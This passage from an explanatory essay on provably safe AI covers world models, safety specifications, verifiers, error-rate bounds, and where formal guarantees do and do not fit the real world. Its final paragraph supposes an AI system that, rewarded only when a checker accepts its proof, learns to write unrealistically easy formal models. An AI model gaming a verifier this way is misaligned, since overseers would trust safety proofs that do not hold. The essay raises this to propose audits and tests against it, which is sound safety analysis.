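- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model corresponds to $M$ and the specification to $P$, and the verifier checks that $M \subseteq P$. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check what it does. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where feasible. This requirement is the fit premise, which the verifier doesn't establish.

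Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. For world models, the lowest level is having no model at all. Higher levels include, in ascending order, a simulator learned from data, a model fully audited by human experts, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest level requires no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The scale for verifiers runs from improvised tests to proofs that a person can read.

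The main reply to the argument from complexity is that a cautious overestimate can be correct without being precise. For example, a world model may set an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Supporters apply this idea to viruses. One could check whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover harm by other routes, such as someone inserting the sequence directly into human cells.

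Other critics doubt that anyone can find an overestimate of human behaviour that is both correct and useful. If a formal model allowed for everything that people might do after reading a chatbot's answer, it would include harmful outcomes for almost any answer, so almost no answer would pass verification. Supporters largely concede this point about chatbots, which they consider a poor fit for their approach. They recommend the approach for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

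Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If the AI system is proved safe for $n$ steps according to the world model, it is safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour day. If the error rate $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the bound is only 75%. Raising the bound to 99% would require $\varepsilon$ to be below about one in 29 million.

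The guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$, which engineers have to estimate from observation because no proof supplies it. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, they would need to observe about 86 million steps without an error, or roughly 300 working days. Even then, the estimate would apply only if conditions stayed the same.

Another reply is that an AI system can carry out dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough for planning, in which case people should be able to build accurate world models too. This is less convincing, because the world could be predictable enough for one dangerous plan to work without being predictable enough for a safety proof that covers every plan.

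Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is worthwhile, but they can still be false.

Omohundro responds by choosing properties that don't require a theory of biology or psychology. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful would require a formal model of the human body, while proving that it makes only sequences approved by a safety board requires one of the machine. The paper he co-authored lists similar targets, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips with a remote off switch. To prevent physical tampering, sensors would erase a device's secret keys if someone tried to open it.

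This makes the proof easier, but the board still has to decide which sequences are harmless. The proof also doesn't protect anyone from a machine that lacks the lock.

The two sides agree on more than the argument might suggest:

| Claim | Critique | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A proof covers the formal model, not the world itself | Accepts | Accept |
| A useful guarantee requires a precise simulation | Accepts | Reject, because a cautious overestimate can be enough |
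| A useful guarantee requires complete starting data | Accepts | Reject, for the same reason |
| AI will help with formal models too late | Accepts | Reject, because AI can already assist human experts |
| Matching a machine to its proof requires continuous inspection | Accepts | Accept that hardware needs protection, but would rely on tamper sensors and cryptography |

### Closed and open environments

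The supporters' case is strongest when engineers can build the environment to match the formal model. For an agent that can only read and edit a calendar, the model fits only if the agent can't act except through its installed tools and each tool does only what its description allows. Engineers don't have to predict whether this will hold, because a program can intercept every call and reject any that the model doesn't allow.

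Another good case is the AI system Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave the same way as the original and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model consists of restrictions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, so it doesn't have to describe human bodies or the weather.

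An agent with unrestricted web access poses much the same problem as a robot in a crowd, because a digital environment can also be open. An engineer might prove that outsiders can't corrupt a particular program. But to prove that the program never damages any server on the internet, the formal model would have to include all those servers, along with flaws that nobody has discovered.

In open physical environments, whether the model fits the world depends on things engineers don't control. The car's safety proof assumes that obstacles never appear closer than its braking distance, but a child can run out from behind a parked van. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving system should monitor such assumptions and, when they fail, switch to a backup with fewer safety requirements. A monitor can't give the car more room to brake, however, so some collisions would remain possible.

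The paper's other physical examples are less formal. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the world model has to cover different homes and tasks. For a medical diagnosis agent, the world model has to describe the human body. The paper lists what these world models should contain but doesn't write them in logic. The critique's objections about complexity and missing data still apply to these examples.

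Whether a proof about the model holds in the world often depends on the property rather than on whether the system is physical. "The robot's arm never moves faster than 0.2 m/s" depends on a motor and a speed limiter that engineers can test. "The robot never hurts anyone" also depends on whether someone trips over it. The first property is much easier to guarantee, but it is useful only to the extent that slow arms prevent injuries.

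### What machine-written proofs change

AI has made the proof premise much easier to establish since 2024. That year, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI systems to translate mathematical writing into formal statements and then prove them. By October 2026, AI systems could find proofs that specialists had long failed to find, including the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis described earlier. Engineers don't have to trust the system that writes a formal proof, because a much simpler program can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

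Better provers don't help establish that the formal model fits the world. If the model of a car lets obstacles jump out of the way, a faster prover will still certify the faulty controller, in less time.

Machine-written formal models can help with the fit premise, though so far mainly for software. The 2026 comparison on TLA+ described earlier checked such models against the real system's recorded steps. Language models often failed this check, but a specialised agent passed it. The check tests the fit premise directly, since a recorded step that the formal model forbids proves that the model doesn't match the system. But it can't detect a mismatch in behaviour that nobody recorded, and a home or a human body doesn't produce a complete log of its steps.

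Language models can also suggest features that an engineer left out, as they did when they listed possible faults for the safe envelopes. Those lists helped, but such lists can miss feasible faults.

The 2024 critique was therefore right that AI would help more with proofs than with describing the physical world. But it predicted that major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all. That was too pessimistic for software, where language models already write useful formal models of real programs.

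Automation also creates a new way for the fit premise to fail. If developers train an AI system to write both the formal model and the proof, and reward it only when the checker accepts the proof, it may learn to write formal models of unrealistically easy environments. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that people can understand and audit, which would make such unrealistic models easier to detect. Developers could also run tests like those of Selvaraj and colleagues on every proposed formal model, so that a proof doesn't count if its model forces obstacles to move.
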